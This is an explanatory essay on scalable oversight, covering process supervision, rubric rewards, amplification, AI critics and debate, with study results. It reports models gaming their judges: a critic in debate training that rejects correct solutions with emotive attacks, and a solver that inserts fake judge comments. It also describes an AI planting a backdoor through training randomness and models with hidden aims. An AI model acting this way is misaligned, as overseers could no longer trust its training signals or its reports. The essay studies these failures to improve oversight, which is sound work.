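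In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues used human judges. They gave agents two research questions that people had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that an agent can complete all the engineering without producing acceptable research.

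In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. This is plausible because models get far more practice with reliable feedback on verifiable work during training. A program can mark millions of attempts at a coding problem, whereas good judgements of research are slow and expensive.

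*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) provides evidence against that view. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Choosing a good experiment takes judgement, and the models were evidently improving at it quickly.

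These findings are compatible, because a task can leave the method open and still have a measurable result. *TasteVal* used a common measure of success to compare efficiency, so it is a poor guide to research whose value is disputed. There is good evidence that a gap exists, but much less that it is growing. Epoch and Kirgis and colleagues found weaknesses at a single point in time, which cannot establish a trend. The gap matters for oversight even if it stays the same size, because people will find it hardest to notice poor work on the tasks where models have had the least reliable feedback.

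### Marking the steps

When a result is hard to judge, people may still be able to judge the steps that led to it. Researchers call this process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which rewards only the result. Process supervision could also catch a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared training models on final answers with training them on reasoning steps. They used school-level word problems and had people check the models' written solutions for mistakes. Training on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as training on steps, and needed less human labelling. But good reasoning required either feedback on the steps or a reward model trained to imitate that feedback. Their best system reduced the share of wrong final answers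 from 16.8%, the previous best, to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right answer, the share containing a reasoning error fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tested step-by-step grading at OpenAI on harder competition problems. People marked individual steps as good, bad or neutral, producing 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. A process reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score a solution. A solution with 20 steps, each 99% likely to be right, scores 0.82. If one step is only 30% likely to be right, the score falls to 0.25.

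The researchers then had a language model write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and picked the solution with the highest score. This gave a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems with the process reward model and 72.4% with a reward model trained on final answers. Taking the most common answer gave a correct result for 69.6%. The two reward models had different training data, so these figures alone do not isolate the effect of marking steps, but process supervision also did better in smaller experiments with matched data. Labelling was about 2.6 times as efficient when people concentrated on wrong solutions that the current reward model scored highly.

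These experiments did more to address the lack of information in a final answer than the shortage of human time. People made about 11 judgements per solution, whereas a program could have checked the final answer with almost no effort. The labellers could also tell whether a step in a school or competition problem was right, but they might not be able to do so for a step in advanced research.

DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models for R1 and abandoned them. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to decide whether an intermediate step was correct. They also expected a model trained against such a reward to exploit its flaws, and retraining the reward model would have taken more training resources. They therefore favoured simple checks of the final answer over process supervision, at least where such checks were available.

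Proofs in ordinary language are hard to check automatically, because the final answer often doesn't show whether the argument is sound. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a verifier model reads a whole proof, lists its flaws and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier could earn its reward by predicting the right score while inventing the flaws, so the researchers trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real. With this feedback, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Unlike Lean's kernel, the verifier is a trained network, and a model that writes proofs can learn to exploit its mistakes.

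### Rubrics for everything else

Outside mathematics, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets. The online shop could mark a bug report like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Shows how to reproduce the fault | 3 | Yes |
| Identifies the cause | 5 | Yes |
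| Says what remains uncertain | 2 | No |

The report scores (3 + 5)/10 = 0.8. A rubric makes the judgement easier to inspect, because the shop can see which criterion the report lost marks on. The judge still has to determine whether the stated cause is correct. If it can't, it gives a confidently stated but made-up cause the same five points as the correct one.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of training on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by doctors, it improved scores by up to about 30% relative to training with a judge that gave each answer one overall mark. Part of the gain may come from learning to satisfy checklists, because HealthBench also marks answers against a rubric.

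Goel, Hazra and colleagues went further into open-ended work in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). They used a model to extract research goals and matching rubrics from published papers, then trained another model to write research plans. A copy of that second model, frozen before training, marked the plans using the rubrics, which the planner could not see. This made marking a plan easier than writing one. In a study that took 225 hours of experts' time, machine-learning researchers preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the rubric criteria.

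These results suggest that rubrics can help apply some expert judgement in areas where no program can check the answer. But the experts compared plans that nobody had carried out, so the 70% may partly reflect plans that only sound better.

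## Can AI assistance make human judges good enough?

When a judge can't tell whether a bug report gives the true cause, another AI system might help by summarising the evidence, answering questions or pointing out mistakes. Most plans for this kind of help are based on the idea that judging work is easier than producing it.

### Is it easier to judge work than to produce it?

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, defended the premise that checking work is easier than doing it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). His clearest examples come from computer science, where NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that many of these problems cannot be solved quickly. A hard Sudoku grid, an example from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, can take an hour to solve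 and a minute to check. Leike sees the same pattern in sport, where spectators can tell who is winning, and in shopping, where people compare smartphones they could not build.

His evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet when two committees judged the same papers, they made the same decision 77% of the time. But NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and even two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Two committees can also agree because they like the same kind of flawed paper.

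The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed the premise the same year. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it isn't evidence that checking is easy in general. Checking is sometimes much harder than producing a solution. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A reviewer could reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. That works with an honest author, but an author who gains by fooling the reviewer will look for a program that only seems to stop. Authors also have the advantage of being able to stick to techniques they understand, while a reviewer has to assess whatever the author chose.

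Leike accepts some of this. He gives the example of an AI system that plants a backdoor in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. He also thinks that if code may be too dangerous to run, rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, since neither expects a lone reviewer to find every hole in a large program. But if someone points to a line of code and supplies an input that makes it fail, the reviewer can usually confirm the fault in minutes. Leike's position therefore requires that some helper finds the important flaws and that the judge can confirm them once they are pointed out. Wentworth's requires that there are important flaws that no available helper will report, or that the judge cannot confirm even when they are reported.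 In software, an attacker can prove that a flaw exists by breaking in. In other fields, people would rarely notice a flaw that nobody could confirm, so the shortage of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano to whether checking is generally easy, because if it is, people can delegate most work safely.

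### Two ways to build a stronger judge

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a method called iterated amplification:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone and breaks it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. The model trains to produce the combined answer directly, without the person or the copies.
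4. The person starts again with the improved model and can now handle harder questions.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns to answer those, which helps the person answer slightly harder ones, and the process repeats. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, then generates most of the training data. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the method as repeatedly training a model to imitate what a person could do with that model's help.

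Christiano and colleagues tested this on five puzzles. In one, the model learns where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times. A question about eight shuffles splits into two questions about four. The method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting per puzzle, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. The researchers acknowledge that a short program did the splitting, so the experiment shows that the training can work, but not whether people can split up the questions they care about.

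In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed using AI agents to help people judge other agents' work. In recursive reward modelling, a person first uses a reward model to train an agent on tasks they can judge alone. That agent then helps the person judge a second agent's work on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. If the task is to write a novel, for example, assistants might summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how each character develops. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel, and the person can judge whether an assistant has done it well.

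Under amplification, the model learns to imitate answers that the person and copies of the model put together. Under recursive reward modelling, it can find answers that they could never have written, as long as they recognise them as good. This also gives the model more room for reward hacking.

Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) sorted tasks into levels. People can judge level-one tasks alone, level-two tasks with an assistant trained on level one, and so on. He said that it quickly becomes hard to know when to trust the assistant. A model might detect that a task lies above the level anyone is checking, and act without constraint. His partial answer is to check some of each assistant's work in the same way, so that work at any level might be inspected.

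### Splitting up a 200-page report

Suppose the online shop's agent writes a 200-page report recommending a new company to process its payments. The manager can't judge the whole report, so an assistant breaks "Is this recommendation sound?" into five questions about fees, security, reliability, the law and the work of switching. It breaks each of those into five, and each of the resulting 25 into five more. This gives 125 small questions, such as "Does the refund fee on page 40 match the company's price list?", each of which a person can answer in a couple of minutes.

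Errors in the small answers pass up to the answers that depend on them. If each of the 125 small answers has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, all of them are right only 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁵). At 99.9% each, the figure is 88%. In Christiano and colleagues' puzzles, accuracy dropped slightly with each extra layer because a correct answer depended on several correct answers below it.

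In practice, the chance of a correct recommendation may be higher than 28%. A wrong refund fee may not change the recommendation, and whoever adds up the fees may notice a total that makes no sense. The manager could also have three assistants answer each small question and take the majority answer. If their mistakes were independent, this would raise the chance of getting all 125 right from 28% to 96%, but it would barely help if the three were copies of one model that misread the price list in the same way. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors grow from one agent to the next or whether training can dampen them.

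A report can have faults even when every small answer is right. The chapter on fees might assume 10,000 payments a day and the chapter on reliability only 1,000, and nobody will notice the conflict without comparing the two. The questions may also leave something out. Leike and colleagues warn that if nobody assesses some aspect of the work, an agent may push it in an arbitrary direction. For example, if no question covers gift cards, the report can recommend a company that doesn't accept them. They suggest having one agent propose the list of questions and another look for gaps in it.

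Other tasks are hard to split at all. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point out that a question about how to solve climate change may lead to questions about the economy, which lead back to predictions about the climate. A lack of expertise is another obstacle. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of untrained crowd workers could judge a new result in string theory, no matter how finely the job is divided.

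A model may also be right for reasons it can't explain step by step. Leike imagines a model writing code that relies on a hunch that a certain number is prime. If the model can offer no evidence, he would throw the code away, even though it might work perfectly. This protects the judge but discards some good work, and the loss grows with the share of a model's skill that it can't explain.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

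To test whether assistance works, researchers need tasks that the judges can't do well alone but that someone else can grade. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested a design called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who use it and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then score the result.

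Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022, using existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants could chat freely with an assistant built on a 52-billion-parameter model. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions taken largely from school, university and professional practice exams. The other used QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story.

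| Share of answers right | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People did better with the assistant than they did alone, and better than the assistant did alone. Its help closed 55% of the gap between non-experts and experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY, although the experts on QuALITY had no time limit.

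On QuALITY, people lacked time, but they could ask the assistant for a quotation and then find it in the story. On MMLU, they lacked knowledge and had to test the assistant indirectly. They asked about each answer separately, restarted the conversation to see whether the assistant would contradict itself, and learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. They still sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. With the assistant, their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, going from below their accuracy to above it. When their combined vote had a confidence of 99%, the highest the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time.

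The study was small, with 100 questions per condition and results from four people on each task. The researchers dropped a fifth person from each group for doing too well alone (84% and 89%). The design called for people who could not do the tasks well alone, but these exclusions also removed the people the assistant was least likely to help. Participants saw the right answer after every question, which real overseers would not, although their accuracy hardly changed between the first and second halves of the work. The assistant was often wrong, but nobody had trained it to mislead participants.

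### Flaws a model recognises and flaws it reports

A critic is a model that helps a human judge by pointing out flaws in another model's output. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained one to criticise summaries that covered a single aspect of a text. In the hardest test, people wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other people found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time when they could see eight criticisms from the model. The share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed (73% alone and 71% with help), so they were not just accepting whatever the model suggested. Even with help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws in a task that took about ten minutes at most.

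The researchers also tested whether a model reports every flaw it can recognise. They had it write two summaries of the same text and chose between them by two methods. The first picked the summary that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model criticised both summaries, people judged how serious each valid criticism was, and the summary with the less serious criticisms was picked. The first method chose better summaries, so the model's ratings contained information that its criticisms left out. The gap was about the same for small and large models.

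This gap resembles the problem of latent knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might, for example, recognise a careless writer by style without knowing of any particular mistake. The gap also depended on the task: it appeared in a logic puzzle but reversed on addition problems and a reading test. Leike thought the gap on summaries was surprisingly small, but found it worrying that larger models didn't close it. Even if the model isn't hiding anything, the gap matters because a judge can act only on the flaws that the critic describes.

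### Critics that invent bugs

OpenAI then moved from summaries to code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each one. The contractors then rated several criticisms of the altered program. Rating was easier than usual because they already knew which bug a good criticism should mention. The researchers trained a reward model on those ratings and used it to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4.

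Contractors reviewing code alone caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT, even though they had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the contractors making fewer comments, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

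CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one, and the researchers could adjust this balance by changing how much they rewarded length. As a hypothetical example, suppose 50 of 1,000 patches contain a serious bug, and a critic flags 40 of those along with 95 sound patches. Checking the 135 flagged patches at ten minutes each takes about 23 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. A more sensitive setting might flag 45 bad patches and 285 sound ones, so finding five more bugs takes another 32 hours.

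Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments could delete the bad ones. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, though still more than people working without help.

In another test, CriticGPT examined ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person who could see its comment lowered the answer's rating substantially 24% of the time. Second reviewers without the critic did so for only 6% of answers rated flawless. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because only the 24% figure is limited to answers it had flagged. A convincing but mistaken comment could also have lowered some ratings. Still, the critic led people to many errors that would otherwise have stayed in the training data.

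McAleese and colleagues did not train a coding model on the improved ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but noted that it might not, because critics may remove some human biases and add new, more consistent ones that a model could learn to exploit.

The error rates in these studies are out of date. They come from models much weaker than today's and from short pieces of text or code, whereas most of the patches that agents now submit change several files. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught bugs in old code that the company's engineers had missed, which suggests that critics have become useful on real software. But the systems that write the software have improved too, and a critic's record alone isn't enough to predict how many bugs a person working with it will miss.

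Leike's talk describes a way to measure how much an AI assistant helps reviewers find flaws. Researchers take real answers from a model and plant a flaw in some of them. They show each reviewer either the original or the flawed version, randomly give half of the reviewers an assistant, and count how many flaws each group finds. An audience member raised the concern that if an AI system plants the flaws, an assistant might notice that someone has tampered with the answer without understanding what is wrong. The assistant would then do better in the test than in real use.

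### When the assistant has the same blind spots

A test with planted flaws can also mislead if the assistant and the author are the same model. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to do both jobs so that any information the author had about its own mistakes would also be available to the assistant. This helps when the author takes a shortcut or makes a slip, but not when both have learned the same falsehood.

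Suppose the shop's agent makes 100 errors, of which 60 are slips and 40 come from a false belief about how the shop's payment system works. An assistant built on the same model finds 90% of the slips and none of the other 40 errors, so it catches 54 in total. If the shop had tested the assistant only on planted slips, it would expect the assistant to catch 90. The manager may also check less carefully whatever the assistant passes, and so miss some of the 40 that they would have caught without it. A model from another company might share fewer of the agent's false beliefs, though it was probably trained on much of the same text.

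A copy of the agent might share its motives as well as its mistakes, which would be worse. If the agent had hidden a flaw on purpose, the copy might choose not to mention it. One response is to reward the second model for exposing the first model's flaws, which is the idea behind debate.

Carlsmith's essay helps identify where shared blind spots matter most by separating judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. People who can't follow a physics textbook may still trust it because they know something about its authors and reviewers. Similarly, a manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss a bug that an employee has carefully hidden. The review can still be good enough if the manager has reason to think the employee isn't hiding any. People have much less of this background evidence about AI systems. A second opinion from the same model adds little of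 it, because any doubt about the process behind the work applies equally to the second opinion.

He also sorts research by how people judge it. They judge some projects by whether a number improves, and ordinary science by experiments and mathematics. They have to judge conceptual work, such as philosophy or forecasting the behaviour of systems that don't exist yet, almost entirely by thinking about it. Conceptual work therefore lacks a check that experiments provide. An experiment's result doesn't depend on what anyone believes, so it can expose a mistake that the author, the assistant and the human judge all share.

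Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automation even so, partly because the AI systems he has in mind need only match the best human researchers, whose work other people already judge. He would start with alignment research that people can test by experiment or check formally, then use the results to improve the methods for judging the rest. The order makes sense, but the two kinds of research are hard to keep apart. An experiment can show that an assistant helped people find bugs planted in this year's code. It is a conceptual question whether the assistant would also help them find bugs that a much more capable system chose to hide, and an assistant that shares that system's blind spots is poorly placed to answer it.

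## Does it help to have two AI systems argue before a judge?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, ideally a person. The systems take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks the winner. The debate is zero-sum, so each system is rewarded for convincing the judge that the other is wrong, even if the two are copies of one model.

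Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) stress in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* that debate is proposed as a way to train models. Most experiments, however, have only staged debates between models that were already trained. In training, copies of one model debate each other many times, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to use arguments that win. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, honest arguments should win more often, and the model should learn to give them.

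### How a dispute narrows to one step

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, disagree about a day's refunds at the shop. Alice claims that eight refunds add up to $400, but the true total is $370. The judge has time to open only one record. Alice has to split her claim into two parts that add up to $400, and Bob chooses which part to dispute.

| Refunds in dispute | Alice's claim | How she splits it | Bob disputes |
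|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | $400 | $190 for 1–4, $210 for 5–8 | 5–8 |
| 5–8 | $210 | $120 for 5–6, $90 for 7–8 | 5–6 |
| 5–6 | $120 | $70 for 5, $50 for 6 | 5 |

The judge opens refund 5, finds that it was $40, and Alice loses. She could not have avoided this by splitting the claim differently, because if a total is wrong, at least one of the parts that add up to it is wrong too. Bob could not win by disputing a correct total either, because an honest Alice would give correct figures at every step, and the last record would match her figure. With a million refunds, the debate would need 20 splits, and the judge would still open only one record.

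### What the theorem covers

Irving, Christiano and Amodei analysed debate using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Their judge can do only a limited amount of work. If a single system presents its case, this judge can settle questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If two debaters play optimally, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger.

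A board game shows how debate can settle a question that a single system could not practically prove to a judge. Suppose each player makes ten moves, with ten options every time, and the question is whether the first player can force a win. A single system trying to prove it would have to show a winning answer to each of ten billion possible sequences of replies. Two debaters can play the game once and let the judge see who wins. If both play perfectly, that one game of 20 moves settles the question, because the debater who claims a forced win has a good answer to every move if the claim is true, and the opponent can prevent the win if it is false.

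The theorem assumes perfect play, which may take more computing power than any real system has, so a debater with the right answer can still lose. It also assumes that the judge gets the last step right.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob could add up the refunds, so he always knew which part of Alice's claim was wrong. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes pointed out that debaters will often lack this knowledge, a difficulty now called the obfuscated arguments problem.

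Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. Bob can run a quick test and learn that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the number's factors. Alice divides the range of possible factors in half and claims that neither half contains one. Bob knows that at least one half does, but finding out which may take far more computing power than he has. Alice may not know which half either. Bob could explain his test to the judge in this case, but a debater's reasons for doubting a conclusion will often be harder to explain.

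The judge can't tell a 1,000-step argument with one hidden flaw from a sound one. If the judge sides with Alice whenever Bob can't find the flaw, she can win with a false argument, but if the judge sides with Bob whenever he insists there is a flaw somewhere, he can defeat a sound one. Checking one step at random would expose the flaw in only one of every 1,000 debates, on average.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have offered two replies. One, doubly-efficient debate (2023), ensures that an honest debater can win with a moderate amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with vastly more, but it works for a more limited class of problems.

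In their prover-estimator debate (2025), Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, Bob gives each a probability of being true, and Alice picks one of his estimates to challenge as too high or too low. If neither of them can tell where the flaw is, Alice can't reliably beat his estimates. But the result can depend on differences too small for any human judge to detect. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent steps, giving each a 99.9% chance of being right makes the conclusion 37% likely, while 99.99% makes it 90% likely.

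The protocol therefore needs a stability condition that the main claim must not depend on small errors in the claims that support it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps this condition but simplifies the rules. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and states which of them are true. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of the smaller claims to debate next. After a set number of rounds, a person judges the remaining claim.

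In one example, Alice defends a statistical assumption that the judge will accept if a majority of published papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says 66 qualify. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 qualify, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Her opponent, Bob, doesn't need to know which ones. A paper picked at random from her 66 has about a one in four chance of being one of them, and ten such picks have a 95% chance of including at least one. If she says that only 50 of the 99 qualify, a single mistake would overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules let him win by objecting to this.

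Li and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ, called fractional block sensitivity. If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob can pick a claim in a way that gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on a false one. For the 66 papers ρ is about 4, and for the 50 papers it is 50. Over d rounds, the chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions, each with one human judgement, would expose a false claim 95% of the time. Breaking every claim into 99 parts and checking them all would take 970,299 judgements.

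The new guarantee is also stronger than the one from 2025, since it covers each individual question and the earlier one held only on average. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, while in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy could depend on how Alice chose to deceive him. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

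But the stability condition excludes much good reasoning. A chain of 1,000 essential steps has a ρ of 1,000, so an honest Alice loses if that chain is her only argument for a true conclusion. Formal proofs are chains like this, and Lean can check them without a debate, but most arguments about research or policy have no such checker.

Even a perfect debate protocol would not show that a trained system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists four other conditions. Training must make the system good at debate, being good at debate must mean that it is mostly honest, it must stay about as honest in use, and the setting it works in must tolerate some errors. Theorems about debate mainly support the link between winning and honesty. A system with hidden aims might argue honestly throughout training and behave differently afterwards, and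 the judge has no direct way to find out.

### Early experiments and the hidden text

The 2018 paper included a small test in which debaters revealed a few pixels of an image to a classifier that could not see the rest. The debate made the classifier more accurate. In two 2022 studies, people judged debates about hard reading questions, but debates of one or two turns did not make the judges more accurate.

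Later studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed. Quanta Magazine described 2024 work by researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the first empirical evidence that debate between two language models helps a judge recognise the truth. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see, and debate helped both human and AI judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also found clear gains in that setting, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

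Debate has an easier task when the text is hidden from the judge, because a debater can win by quoting the decisive passage. That helps a judge who lacks time to read 200 pages. But success with hidden text is poor evidence that debate would help a judge who could read all of it and still not understand it.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, went further by training the debaters. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but the task was again to answer reading questions about a text hidden from the judge.

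### People and AI models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used no hidden text and relied instead on the judges' lack of knowledge. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about subjects such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements in three turns each of at most 100 words. They collected 507 human judgements in five conditions. In the basic debate condition, non-experts chose a statement, read the debate and chose again.

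| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. In the consultancy condition, where Claude argued for one statement and the person could ask questions, people's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

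The improvement for people is encouraging but modest. The percentages correspond to 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after it. In a group that size, the margin of error on 57.6% is about ten points either way, so the final result may be no better than chance. The final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could also easily be due to chance. The study therefore gives fair evidence that reading a debate corrected more answers than it made wrong, but much weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. More confident answers were more likely to be right. Among people who had read a debate, including those who went on to discuss it in groups, answers given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of answers were that confident.

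The AI judges probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to gain from a debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. They also told some AI judges to start with a false belief about the subject, to imitate a mistaken person. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly less accurate in this role, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These judges had also been told to answer from their assigned point of view, which may partly explain why debate didn't correct them more often.

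### When a critic adds something

Forcing a model to defend a false statement may make the comparison unfair, since a model wouldn't normally choose to. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had one model solve a problem and defend its own answer, while a critic was free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The baseline was the same setup without the critic. The judge's score, out of 100, gave equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

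| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |

The two smallest differences are indistinguishable from zero. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer, and the judge checked the critic's objections against the problem. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge mostly summarised the objections and checked the answer much less often than it had without a critic.

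Five pairings are too few to rule out other explanations. The pairings that benefited were also the most capable, and a later account that adds mathematics problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Either way, a developer can measure both abilities on problems with known answers before relying on a debate.

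Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. The share they approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. For training, reducing wrong approvals is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections, because every approved mistake earns a reward. A single critique produced nearly all of this improvement, and letting the two sides rebut each other made no measurable difference. At least on tasks like these, debate between models that are already trained adds little to what a good stand-alone critic provides.

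### Training debaters against a fixed judge

The argument for debate depends on what happens in training, when the debaters adapt to the judge. Wells and colleagues trained a model to play both a solver, which proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems, and a critic, which attacked them. A weaker model judged the exchange. The solver improved during training and became more accurate than a solver trained without a critic, but less accurate than one rewarded directly for right answers.

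Meanwhile the critic learned to fool the judge, which rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic criticized every solution in harsh, emotive language, correct or not. In a longer version of the game, it first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

The solver could still improve because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose the critic pressures the judge into rejecting most solutions, so that it accepts 10% of right ones and 2% of wrong ones. Right solutions still earn five times as much on average, so training favours them. It would no longer do so if the critic's attacks succeeded equally often against right and wrong solutions. Wells and colleagues attribute the judge's excessive rejections to the rules of their game, which always reward the critic for a rejection and give it the last word.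 Their main results come from a single training run for each version of the game, and they spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on the baseline's.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge, which stayed fixed throughout. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The judge never saw the answer key, which the researchers used only for measurement.

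Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge, or from a nonexistent critic, into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial, and the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

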